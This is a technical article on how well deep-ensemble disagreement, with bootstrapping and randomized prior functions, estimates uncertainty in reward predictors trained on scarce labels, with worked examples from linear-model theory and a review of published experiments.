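# Deep ensembles as uncertainty estimates for reward predictors trained on few labels

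## Reward predictors, scarce labels and ensemble disagreement

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to maximise reward. The reward is a number that measures how well the policy is doing its task. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. In tasks without a built-in score, a person has to judge the behaviour, which usually takes far more effort than recording it. A robotics laboratory can log thousands of runs of an arm but have time to rate only a few dozen.

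A common way to deal with the shortage of labels is to train a model on the few labelled episodes (recorded runs from start to finish) to predict the reward for a piece of behaviour. This reward predictor then scores the unlabelled episodes, and the policy learns from all the episodes as though the predicted rewards were real. People who work on language models call the predictor a reward model, and their episodes typically consist of a prompt and one reply.

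In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) used about 8,000 logged episodes for each of four manipulation tasks with a simulated robot arm. In one version of the experiment, between 181 and 371 episodes per task had a single label for the whole episode. In another, between 16 and 47 episodes per task had a label for every timestep, so as few as one episode in 500 was labelled.

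A predictor trained on so few labels makes mistakes. Because the policy is trained to maximize reward, an episode scored too high does more damage than one scored too low. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies this overestimation as the flaw in the plain fill-in method, and subtracts a penalty wherever the predicted reward is uncertain.

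Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, build on that method and put the cost of uncertain rewards into a formula. With high probability,

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \Gamma \;+\; \frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\!\left[\sigma(s,a)^2\right]}$$

The left side is the return lost by using the learned policy $\hat\pi$ instead of the best one, $\pi^\star$. The term $\Gamma$ depends only on the logged behaviour, so labelling doesn't change it. The other term contains the reward predictor's uncertainty $\sigma$, averaged over the states and actions that the best policy would visit. Here $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the width of the confidence interval. More labels help by shrinking $\sigma$, and they help most for states and actions that a good policy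 would visit.

Zhang and colleagues calculate the $\sigma$ in this bound without an ensemble. They assume that the reward is linear in known features, which lets them compute $\sigma$ directly with matrix algebra. It is large for combinations of features that the labelled data barely cover. The same algebra guarantees that the true reward exceeds the cautious estimate by at most $2\alpha\sigma$. The linear assumption does not hold for a deep network, so the guarantee no longer applies. The usual alternative, which the 2023 data-sharing paper also proposes for its general case, is to train several predictors and use the spread of their predictions as $\sigma$. Whether the spread is a good substitute has to be tested empirically.

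### Step rewards, returns and comparisons

Labels come in several forms, and the form affects what disagreement between ensemble members can mean. The most detailed form is a reward for every step of an episode. Fitting a predictor to these rewards is ordinary regression, or classification if the reward is only "solved" or "not solved", as it was for the robot arm.

An episode return is coarser because it is the sum of the step rewards, and many different assignments of reward to steps give the same total. A success mark is coarser still. The episode labels that Konyushkova and colleagues used recorded that the arm had succeeded at some point in the run, but not when.

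People are often poor at giving numerical ratings. Konyushkova and colleagues describe an earlier technique, reward sketching, in which an annotator watches an episode and draws a curve of how well it is going. The heights of these curves are not accurate in absolute terms, so its inventors trained on the ranking of moments within them. In work on language models, annotators mostly choose the better of two replies instead of giving numbers.

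The standard way to turn comparisons into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods in reward models, states it as follows. For a prompt $x$ and two replies $y$ and $y'$,

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

where $y \succ y'$ means that the judge prefers $y$. Two replies with equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward function $r$ until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible. The same formula works for two robot episodes, with the return of each in place of the reward of a reply.

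### Building an ensemble and measuring its disagreement

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the recipe that much later work starts from. Take five networks of the same design. Start each from different random weights, feed each the whole training set in its own random order, and train them separately. Each network outputs two numbers for an input $x$, a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$, and training minimises

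$$\frac{(y-\mu_m(x))^2}{2\sigma_m^2(x)} + \frac{\log \sigma_m^2(x)}{2}$$

over the labels $y$. A large variance softens the charge for a miss, and the second term charges for the large variance itself, so the network does best by matching its variance to the size of its misses. The recipe also has an optional step, training on slightly perturbed inputs, which helped on some datasets and made little difference on others.

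The authors tried bootstrapping too, which gives every network its own random resample of the data, and found that it made results worse. A resample holds only about 63% of the distinct data points. With 16 labelled episodes each member would see about ten of them, which is a real price to pay for variety. (A fixed random function added to each member's output is another source of variety, and it leaves the data whole.)

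Networks that fit the labels have to give roughly the same predictions where labels are dense, but where there are none, their predictions depend on the random initialization and can differ. Ensemble members built on one shared pretrained network may still agree there, because they begin with much in common.

For $M$ members with predictions $r_1,\dots,r_M$ on one input, the ensemble's prediction is the mean $\bar r$, and the disagreement is the standard deviation:

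$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(r_m-\bar r)^2}$$

*RewardUQ* uses this definition for its ensembles. It is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that comes from lack of data and that more labels would reduce. The remainder, aleatoric uncertainty, is noise in the labels themselves: two judges differ over the same pair of summaries, or one judge differs from herself on another day. If $Y$ is the label, $X$ the input and $\theta$ the parameters of a member picked at random, the total variance splits exactly:

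$$\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid X] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,\theta]\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid X,\theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

In the deep ensemble of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, the aleatoric term is the average of the five predicted variances $\sigma_m^2$. The epistemic term is the variance of the five means, which is $s^2$ except that the sum of squared deviations is divided by $M$ instead of $M-1$.

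The variance of a comparison label can be split into noise and disagreement between ensemble members, which represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose four members predict the chance that a judge prefers the first of two replies. If all four predict 0.5, the variance is 0.25 and all of it is noise, because the members agree that the judge is equally likely to prefer either reply. If two predict 0.1 and two predict 0.9, the average and total variance are the same, but 0.16 of the variance is disagreement and only 0.09 is noise. Another label would be informative in the second case but would add very little in the first. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, judged that the noise in human comparisons of summaries varies widely from pair to pair and is often large enough to obscure the epistemic part, so total uncertainty is a poor guide to what the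 ensemble has yet to learn.

The split also depends on a modelling choice. *RewardUQ* points out that Bradley-Terry attributes all the noise to the judge's choice and none to the reward, so the spread of the members' rewards counts as purely epistemic. Some researchers instead let the model learn a noise variance for each reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot determine this variance, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The paper solves this by collecting more absolute labels, which record whether a reply clears each of two fixed thresholds.

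### Offsets that comparisons leave open

Even without a learned variance, comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined. Add 10 to every score that a model gives for one prompt, and all the differences between replies stay the same, and so do all the predicted preferences. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write this as

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$$

Adding any function $C$ of the prompt alone to a reward predictor $r$ doesn't change how well it fits the comparisons, so each member of an ensemble can end up with its own $C$.

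If one ensemble member scores two replies 1 and 3, and another scores them 11 and 13, both put the second reply ahead by 2 and predict that a judge will prefer it with probability 0.88. Yet their disagreement on each reply, measured by the sample standard deviation, is 7.07, all of it due to the constant offset of 10 between their scores. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for collecting preference data with fewer labels, warns of the same arbitrary drift among its ensemble's outputs, and *RewardUQ* calls the correction crucial and often overlooked.

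Numerical returns and true-or-false verdicts on single texts do not have this problem, since each label fixes a level. With comparisons, the number of undetermined constants depends on which items the judges compared. If they compared robot episodes freely across the whole collection, one constant is undetermined. If they only compared replies to the same prompt, there is one for each prompt.

The usual remedy is to centre the rewards during training. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty, $\eta\,(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-))^2$, which pulls the sum of the two rewards in each labelled pair towards zero. The penalty acts only on training prompts, so the members' levels can still differ on new prompts, where the disagreement is supposed to be informative. It is safer to remove the offset at scoring time, either by subtracting each member's average over several replies to the prompt from its scores,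 or by measuring the disagreement on differences, $r_m(x,y)-r_m(x,y')$, in which $C$ cancels. In the example with two members, both methods give a disagreement of zero.

Centring can make scores less useful for comparing replies across prompts. *Poolwise* (2026), which evaluates reward models for that use, compared centred and raw scores from two publicly available reward models. For both models, the centred scores did worse on helpfulness ratings, a summarisation test and a check of instruction-following. The level of a raw score therefore evidently carries some information, even though the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine it. Losing that information doesn't matter when measuring disagreement within a prompt, but it might when ranking a mixed pool of episodes by how uncertain they are.

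*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) had ten reward models score the same replies and found that the median variance across the ten was above 3.81 on every dataset tested. To check how much of this disagreement came from constant offsets, the paper also examined the differences between replies' rewards, which would be identical across models that differed only by a constant. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) ran the same check on ten models and found substantial variance in the differences, so constant offsets cannot explain all of the disagreement. The two set-ups are so alike that they are best counted as one piece of evidence. The 2025 paper concludes that the disagreement reflects meaningful variance in learned preferences, but its result does not establish this. Members could rank every reply identically and still show variance in the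 differences if one member's differences were twice as large as another's. Even if the learned preferences do vary, the variance is not necessarily larger where the reward is wrong.

### Three tests of disagreement

Testing this requires episodes whose true rewards are known but were not used in training, which a simulator can supply. Each test episode $i$ has a disagreement $s_i$ and a reward error $e_i = |\bar r_i - r_i^{\text{true}}|$, and we can ask three separate questions about these pairs.

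Rank correlation measures whether episodes with more disagreement also tend to have more error. Spearman's coefficient replaces each $s_i$ and $e_i$ with its position in the ordering and correlates the positions. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The units of $s_i$ and $e_i$ do not affect the coefficient. A good ordering is enough for deciding which episodes to send to a labeller or throw out.

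Calibration of scale is stricter because it requires disagreement to match the typical size of the error. For example, episodes with a disagreement of about 2 should have a typical error of about 2. This matters when a training procedure subtracts a multiple of $s$ from the predicted reward, because the subtraction treats disagreement and reward as being in the same units.

Coverage concerns intervals. If errors follow a bell curve, the range $\bar r \pm 1.28\,s$ should contain the true reward in 80% of episodes.

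An ensemble's disagreement can rank episodes perfectly by error and still badly understate the size of the errors. Suppose four episodes have disagreements of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The rank correlation is 1, but the errors are ten times the disagreements. None of the 80% intervals contains the true reward, since even the widest extends only 0.51 either side of the mean. With a few spare labels, one can estimate the factor of ten and multiply the disagreements by it, but rescaling cannot correct a bad ordering.

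Something close to this happens with real networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks by plain squared error to predict the release year of songs, and built intervals from the spread of the five predictions. The 80% intervals contained only 20% of the test observations. Their other regression results show that accuracy can reveal little about such a failure. On Boston house prices, five squared-error networks had a typical error of 3.09, against 3.28 for the full method with learned variances, a difference well within the noise. But on negative log-likelihood, which also scores the stated uncertainty (lower is better), the squared-error networks scored 17.28 and the full method 2.41. Using ten squared-error networks instead of five improved their score only to 10.61.

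These results are a slightly unfair test of disagreement, defined here as the spread of the means. The test observations contain label noise, which this spread excludes by design, so even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would have produced intervals that were too narrow. The results show that disagreement cannot serve as the total uncertainty about a noisy label, but they do not establish how often intervals based on it cover the true reward.

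Human comparisons record only choices, so there is no true reward to check predictions against. *RewardUQ* therefore groups comparisons by predicted probability and checks whether, for example, responses given about a 0.7 chance of being preferred are chosen about 70% of the time. For the upper and lower bounds that come from disagreement, it counts only violations, which occur when a group's average lower bound is above the observed frequency or its average upper bound is below it. A model with bounds of 0 and 1 on every comparison would have no violations, so a low score is hard to interpret without knowing how wide the bounds are.

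An ensemble can also give accurate preference probabilities while its disagreement ranks pairs poorly by error. Gleave and Irving's ensembles gave overall preference probabilities that matched human choices well. In a second experiment, an oracle model supplied the labels, so the exact error on each pair was known. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. The match in overall probabilities reflects total uncertainty, which can be accurate where label noise dominates even if the epistemic part is badly misallocated across pairs.

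Two made-up episodes, each scored by the same five members, show what a failure of ordering looks like from the inside.

| Episode | Members' scores | Mean | Disagreement | True return | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 7, 8, 7 | 7 | 0.71 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 3, 9, 5, 8, 5 | 6 | 2.45 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

Disagreement is more than three times as large on episode B as on episode A, but the error is ten times as large on A. The 80% interval for A (6.1 to 7.9) misses the true return by a wide margin, while the interval for B (2.9 to 9.1) easily contains it. Someone who could label only one episode and chose the more uncertain one would label B and learn almost nothing.

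Penalizing disagreement makes the ensemble's ranking error worse here. One rule that Eisenstein and colleagues test subtracts the standard deviation from the mean. The wrong episode, A, already scores higher on the mean alone, by 7 to 6. After the subtraction, it scores higher by 6.29 to 3.55.

Nothing about this example is mathematically odd. For any input, the average squared error of the individual members splits into two parts:

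$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(r_m-r^{\text{true}})^2 = (\bar r-r^{\text{true}})^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(r_m-\bar r)^2$$

The first part is the squared reward error, and the second is the squared disagreement divided by $M$. For episode B the sum is 0.25 + 4.8, because the members are far off in different directions and their errors mostly cancel in the mean. For episode A it is 25 + 0.4, because all five members are too high by similar amounts. Only the second part can be computed without the true return, and the identity does not limit how large the first can be when the second is small.

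## What bootstrapping and random priors add: theory and synthetic tests

The members of a standard deep ensemble differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. If the effects of these differences fade during training, the members give an unlabelled episode nearly the same score, even if that score is wrong.

Bootstrapping and randomized prior functions (fixed random functions added to the members' outputs) also make the ensemble's members differ from one another. Both entered deep reinforcement learning through work on exploration, where an agent has to seek out the parts of its environment it knows least about. For linear models, the exact contribution of each can be derived algebraically.

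### Bootstrapped heads

Statisticians use the bootstrap to find out how much an estimate depends on the particular sample it was computed from. They draw a new sample of the same size from the original one, with replacement, and recompute the estimate. They repeat this many times, and the spread of the resulting estimates approximates the spread they would get by collecting new samples.

Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, adapted this idea to a Q-network, a neural network that predicts the total future reward of each action an agent could take. Training many separate networks is expensive, so for their Atari experiments they used one large network whose last layers split into ten heads, each with its own predictions. For every step $t$ of recorded experience and every head $k$, the method draws a random mask $m_t^k$ and multiplies the head's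 training gradient by it:

$$g_t^k = m_t^k\,\big(y_t - Q_k(s_t,a_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta Q_k(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $Q_k(s_t,a_t)$ is the head's prediction for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $y_t$ is the value it should have predicted. A mask of 0 excludes the step from that head's training. If the mask is a coin flip, each head trains on about half the data. Poisson masks, which take the values 0, 1, 2 and so on with an average of 1, approximate sampling with replacement. Exponential masks give every data point some weight, though the weights are very uneven. The same masks work for a reward predictor, with labelled episodes in place of steps. Sharing most of the network saves computation but, as Osband and colleagues acknowledge, it reduces the diversity between heads.

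The masks mattered in a small regression test, where they fitted 50 networks to twenty noisy points from a wavy curve, with no points in the middle. Bootstrapping the data was essential there for getting meaningful uncertainty. In Atari games, the algorithm performed about equally well whatever share of the data each head saw, so they gave every head all of it, and the "bootstrapped" agent in their main experiments did not bootstrap its data.

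They offer several explanations for this. The most important is probably that each head learned from targets computed with its own earlier predictions, so small initial differences could grow during training. A reward predictor's labels, by contrast, are fixed, and every member fits the same ones, as in the regression test. The Atari result is therefore a poor reason to expect random starting weights to keep reward predictors diverse.

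### Randomized prior functions

Bootstrapping adds almost no disagreement where the nearby labels are all the same, which matters when most labelled episodes are failures. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates this with eleven points spaced evenly from −1 to 1. The rightmost point has the label 5 and the other ten have the label 0. An ordinary ensemble of small networks fitted these points exactly and showed almost no disagreement anywhere. A bootstrapped ensemble disagreed widely to the right of the data, because about 35% of resamples leave out the 5. It still showed almost no disagreement to the left, because the nearby labels are 0 in every resample.

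The same situation can easily arise in a robot dataset. If every labelled episode of a certain kind of grasp failed, each bootstrapped member will learn that such grasps fail, and probably that similar but untried grasps fail too. The ensemble will then be confident about both the tried and untried grasps.

Randomized prior functions address this by giving each member a source of variety that doesn't come from the data. To train member $k$:

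1. Create a network $f_k$ with random starting weights.
2. Perturb the labelled data, by adding noise to the labels or by resampling.
3. Create a second random network $p_k$ and freeze its weights.
4. Train $f_k$ so that the sum $f_k(x)+\beta\,p_k(x)$ fits the perturbed labels.
5. Use the sum, not $f_k$ alone, as the member's prediction.

Suppose a labelled episode has a return of 5, and the scaled priors of two members give it 2 and −1. Their adjustable networks learn to output 3 and 6, so both members predict 5. On a distant unlabelled episode, the priors might be −3 and 4. The adjustable networks have no label there to train on, so if both output about 4, the members predict 1 and 8. The different priors therefore make the members disagree far from the labels, unless the adjustable networks' corrections happen to carry over to the new episode.

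The prior scale $\beta$ controls how large this disagreement can be. Osband and colleagues varied it in a task where an agent had to swing a pole upright and balance it. With small values, the agent soon settled on doing nothing and received no reward. The prior's influence took longer to fade with large values, though the researchers expected the agent to learn eventually. In a reward predictor, any remaining influence from the prior is an error in the predictions, so making $\beta$ as large as possible isn't a safe default.

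The 2018 paper also tried a more familiar kind of regularization, which pulls each network's weights towards their random starting values. This had little effect in a family of grid problems where only one sequence of actions out of $2^N$ leads to a reward. With 20 members in each ensemble and grid sizes $N$ from 5 to 60, only the ensemble with added prior functions scaled to the large grids. The authors think this is probably because a large network has so many weights that constraining them does little to control the output, whereas an added function acts on the output directly. The experiments show that priors keep the members diverse in unvisited places, but they measured how quickly agents found rewards and did not compare disagreement with error.

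### What each ingredient contributes in a linear model

Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, separated the ingredients by putting them into one formula. Their model is linear regression: the label for input $x_t$ is $y_t=\theta_*^\top x_t$ plus noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$, where $\theta_*$ holds the true coefficients. Before seeing any labels, the coefficients have independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_0^2$, which is the prior. Member $m$ minimises the perturbed loss

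$$\sum_t \frac{\nu_t}{2}\Big(\theta^\top x_t-[\,y_t+z_{t,m}]\Big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\big\|\theta-\tilde\theta_m\big\|^2$$

The weight $\nu_t$ sets how much label $t$ counts, and $\lambda$ is the regularization strength. The two random terms make the members differ. The noise $z_{t,m}$, with variance $\hat\sigma_t^2$, perturbs each label and serves the same purpose as bootstrapping. Member $m$ is regularized towards the random vector $\tilde\theta_m$, whose entries have variance $\hat\sigma_0^2$. In a linear model, this is equivalent to adding a prior function.

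Proposition 2 in the paper covers the case without either random term. All members then minimise the same strictly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, so they all reach that point whatever their starting weights. Their disagreement is therefore zero for every input, including inputs unlike any in the labelled data.

With both random terms, the ensemble can be exactly right. Proposition 1 sets the label perturbation equal to the true noise ($\hat\sigma_t^2=\sigma_t^2$), the spread of the priors equal to the true prior ($\hat\sigma_0^2=\sigma_0^2$), each data weight to $1/\sigma_t^2$, and $\lambda$ to $1/\sigma_0^2$. Each member is then a random draw from the exact posterior, the distribution of the coefficients given the labels. The covariance of the members shows why:

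$$\hat\Sigma=A^{-1}\Big(\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_t \nu_t^2\hat\sigma_t^2\,x_tx_t^\top}_{\text{perturbed labels}}+\underbrace{\lambda^2\hat\sigma_0^2 I}_{\text{priors}}\Big)A^{-1},\qquad A=\textstyle\sum_t\nu_t\,x_tx_t^\top+\lambda I$$

With the settings in Proposition 1, the two terms in the bracket add up to $A$, so $\hat\Sigma=A^{-1}$, the exact posterior covariance. Leaving out either ingredient removes its term.

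In a two-dimensional example with prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.25, the data weight is 4 and the regularization is 1. All four labelled episodes have features $(1,0)$, so they give information about the first coefficient only. The matrix $A$ has $4\times4+1=17$ and 1 on its diagonal. In the bracket, the perturbed labels contribute $4\times4^2\times0.25=16$ on the first axis and nothing on the second, while the priors contribute 1 on each. Dividing the totals by $17^2=289$ on the first axis and by 1 on the second gives the variances below, and their square roots are the disagreements.

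| What differs between members | Variance, first axis | Variance, second axis | Disagreement on (1,0) | Disagreement on (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perturbed labels | 16/289 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Priors | 1/289 | 1 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Perturbed labels and priors | 1/17 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Exact posterior, for comparison | 1/17 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 |

Label perturbation alone estimates uncertainty almost perfectly in the labelled direction. It is useless in the unlabelled direction, where ensemble members disagree less than they do in the labelled one, so it ranks the two kinds of episode in the wrong order. Random priors alone estimate uncertainty correctly in the unlabelled direction but understate it by a factor of about four in the labelled direction. Priors are therefore more important for finding reward errors caused by missing labels.

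If the assumptions hold, the average squared error of the posterior mean equals the posterior variance, but even the exact posterior does not predict individual errors. In the example, the episode at $(1,0)$ has a larger error than the one at $(0,1)$ about 15% of the time, although its posterior standard deviation is only a quarter as large. The rank correlation between disagreement and error will therefore be below 1 even for an ideal ensemble, and it will be lower still when the test episodes all have similar posterior standard deviations.

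The table also describes an ensemble with infinitely many members. With only five, the measured standard deviation is typically off by about a third, which makes the ordering less reliable. Random priors make the members' disagreement a better measure of uncertainty, but in a small ensemble they also make the prediction slightly worse, because they don't fully cancel in the mean. On the second axis, where the exact mean is 0, the average of five priors has a variance of 1/5, which raises the expected squared error from 1 to 1.2.

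### What priors alone miss

A larger prior scale cannot make up for the missing label perturbation. In the example, an ensemble with priors alone has variances of $\hat\sigma_0^2/289$ and $\hat\sigma_0^2$. Raising $\hat\sigma_0^2$ to 17 would correct the variance on the first axis, but the variance on the second would then be 17 instead of 1. The ratio between the two variances is 289 to 1 whatever the prior scale, while the exact ratio is 17 to 1.

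This is a general pattern. When the mean is correct, the covariance from priors alone is proportional to the square of the exact posterior covariance, so it exaggerates the contrast between directions. Theorem 1 turns the mismatch into a lower bound. It measures the distance between the exact posterior and the ensemble by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For $T$ labels in $d$ dimensions, the expected divergence is at least

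$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\frac{1+T\bar\gamma}{1+T\gamma_i}$$

Each $\gamma_i$ is the signal-to-noise ratio in one direction, which is how much the reward is expected to vary along that direction in the data, divided by the variance of the label noise. Their average is $\bar\gamma$. If all the ratios are equal, the bound is zero. In the example they are 4 and 0, and the bound is 0.78. The best possible prior variance, 9, achieves exactly this value, but it is a compromise that is wrong on both axes (variances of about 0.03 and 9).

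The main finding of Dwaracherla and colleagues is that bootstrapping helps when the signal-to-noise ratio varies across inputs. They note that uneven coverage is enough to make it vary, even when the noise is the same everywhere, as it is in their example. A few dozen labelled episodes from a large archive will usually cover it unevenly.

The distortion can change the order of episodes by uncertainty as well as the scale. The exact posterior gives a standard deviation of 2.43 to an episode with features $(10,0)$, an extreme case of the labelled kind, and 1 to an episode with features $(0,1)$. With priors alone, the disagreements are 0.59 and 1, so the second episode wrongly looks more uncertain. Changing the prior scale doesn't correct the order, because it multiplies every disagreement by the same number.

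Priors alone can work well in two situations. The first is when the noise is constant and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, although the right prior scale then depends on the number of labels. With the variances from the example, the members' priors need a variance of about 65 for 16 labels and 641 for 160. The second is when the labels are nearly noise-free, because perturbing them by their true noise would hardly change them. A simulator's success signal may be close to noise-free, but human ratings generally won't be.

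### Random starting weights in wide networks

Proposition 2 does not show that ordinary deep ensembles have zero disagreement, because a neural network's loss is not a single bowl. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) studies very wide networks. As the number of units per layer goes to infinity, training changes the network's function as if the network were linear in its weights. The neural tangent kernel $\Theta$, a fixed function of two inputs, describes how much correcting the output at one input changes the output at the other.

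Write $f_0$ for the random function that a network computes before training, $\mathcal X$ for the training inputs and $\mathcal Y$ for their labels. After training with squared error on noise-free labels, the network computes

$$f(x)=\underbrace{\Theta(x,\mathcal X)\,\Theta(\mathcal X,\mathcal X)^{-1}\,\mathcal Y}_{\text{same for every member}}+\underbrace{f_0(x)-\Theta(x,\mathcal X)\,\Theta(\mathcal X,\mathcal X)^{-1}f_0(\mathcal X)}_{\text{differs between members}}$$

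The second part is the initial random function minus what training has removed. It is zero at the training points and can be large far from them. The starting weights of a wide network therefore already behave a little like a randomized prior function, which explains how the members of an ordinary deep ensemble can disagree usefully.

This built-in prior doesn't match how the network learns. The initial functions vary according to one kernel, while training spreads corrections according to another, $\Theta$, which includes extra contributions from the layers before the last. The spread of an ordinary wide ensemble therefore isn't the posterior for any prior. He and colleagues add the missing variation by giving each member a fixed random function, computed from the network's own gradients, so that the total initial variation matches $\Theta$. In the infinite-width limit, each trained member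 is then an exact draw from a posterior.

Their Proposition 2 shows that, with noise-free labels and unlimited members, the modified ensemble has the same mean prediction as the ordinary one and at least as much variance. The extra function can therefore increase disagreement between members without changing the reward estimate. This is useful if the ordinary ensemble was overconfident, but the authors say that we cannot determine from theory, in general, when it will be, because real models are always misspecified to some degree.

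In their experiments, the modified ensembles helped more the further the test data were from the training data. On a one-dimensional curve with 20 training points in two clusters, ordinary ensembles and ensembles with Osband-style regularization towards random priors were both overconfident away from the clusters, while the modified ensemble matched the exact posterior. They also trained ensembles to predict flight delays, using the first 700,000 flights of 2008 for training and later ones for testing. The modified ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones on the flights directly after the training data and better on later flights, where conditions had changed more.

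The image results were mixed. After training on handwritten digits, the modified ensembles of ten networks made about 0.2% more errors on new digits. A further test included images from another dataset, for which any answer counted as wrong. Among predictions with a confidence above 0.6, the modified ensembles had over 15% lower error than every alternative. But there was no clear difference when the ensembles were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested with pictures of house numbers included. The results also depended a good deal on the scale of the added function, and adjusting it could trade accuracy on familiar data for caution on unfamiliar data.

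### The dispute over bootstrapping

In experiments with deep networks, bootstrapping has mostly made ensembles worse. In *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015), ensembles trained on resampled images outperformed a single network by less than ensembles that differed only in their starting weights. The paper repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 31,500 distinct images, about as many distinct images as a resample contains. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount, so the main harm came from losing data rather than from duplicates. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) also found that resampling made ensembles worse in every experiment. In reinforcement learning, *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) trained each head of a bootstrapped Q-network on 75% of the data, and performance fell in the environments it tested.

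Lost data is not the whole problem with bootstrapping, so a gentler resampling scheme may not be enough to fix it. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) adjusted for the percentage of distinct data points and found that bootstrapped ensembles still had no advantage over simpler ones. They therefore questioned the value of randomizing the data as a source of uncertainty in deep learning.

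Dwaracherla and colleagues reply that this study used small ensembles and problems with little label noise, where their theory also predicts that bootstrapping won't help. Their more serious objection is that the study evaluated the ensembles by their marginal predictions. A marginal prediction is the probability of a label for one input. A joint prediction is the probability of a set of labels together.

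The difference matters because a marginal prediction can hide disagreement. In the earlier example, the four members that all predict 0.5 and the four that split between 0.1 and 0.9 have the same average, so any score based on single labels rates the two ensembles equally. But the first ensemble gives a probability of $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001, that ten independent judgments all favour the first reply. The second gives 0.17, because half of its members assign that outcome a probability of about 0.35. If the true preference is strong, the second ensemble does far better on the joint score because its members disagree.

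Marginal scores, which make up much of the evidence against bootstrapping, are therefore a poor measure of how well the ensemble's disagreement reflects uncertainty. They still matter because a reward predictor also has to be accurate.

### Tests with joint predictions

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested prior functions and bootstrapping in neural networks by comparing three ensembles: one with only random starting weights, one with added prior functions, and one with both prior functions and bootstrapping. They did not test bootstrapping without priors. For the joint score, they picked two random inputs at a time and had each ensemble predict ten labels spread over them.

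The first set of problems came from the Neural Testbed, a public collection of artificial two-class classification tasks. A random network with 50 hidden units per layer generates the labels, so the true class probabilities are known. The inputs have 2, 10 or 100 dimensions, and the number of training labels is 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times the number of dimensions. Each ensemble had 100 members.

On the tasks with 100 dimensions, the ensembles were indistinguishable from a single network by marginal scores but clearly different by joint scores. When the researchers chose the best settings for each problem, random starting weights gave some improvement over a single network, prior functions gave a much larger one, and bootstrapping added nothing further. When they used the same settings for all problems, however, the ensemble with bootstrapping did best, which makes it useful when there are too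 few labels to tune the prior scale.

Priors mattered more when training sets were small. On the 100-dimensional tasks with little label noise, the ensemble without priors scored close to random guessing when it had the fewest labels. Having a prior of roughly the right scale mattered more than setting the scale exactly.

The researchers then created uneven noise by switching a quarter of the labels in one class to the other. Over 100 random repetitions, bootstrapping improved the joint predictions of the ensemble with priors, as Theorem 1 suggests, but had no clear effect on its marginal predictions. In the 10-dimensional tasks, most of the gain came at intermediate amounts of data. The prior dominates when there are very few labels, and little uncertainty remains when there are very many.

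The CIFAR-10 experiments used training sets of 10, 100, 1,000 and 50,000 photographs. In ensembles that again had 100 members, prior functions greatly improved the joint predictions, especially with the smaller training sets, but hardly changed the marginal ones. In ensembles of ten, bootstrapping did not improve on well-tuned priors. Training each member on only half the data made even the marginal predictions worse, which is consistent with the results of Nixon and colleagues.

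The results changed when the researchers corrupted the full training set by randomly relabelling 25% of the images in five of the ten classes as one of the other five. The ensemble with priors now did about as well as the one without, perhaps because this kind of prior function was ineffective here. Bootstrapping that kept 75% or 90% of the data for each member clearly improved the joint predictions, and the 90% version also improved the marginal ones. This is the paper's best evidence for bootstrapping with real images, but it comes from 50,000 labels rather than a few dozen.

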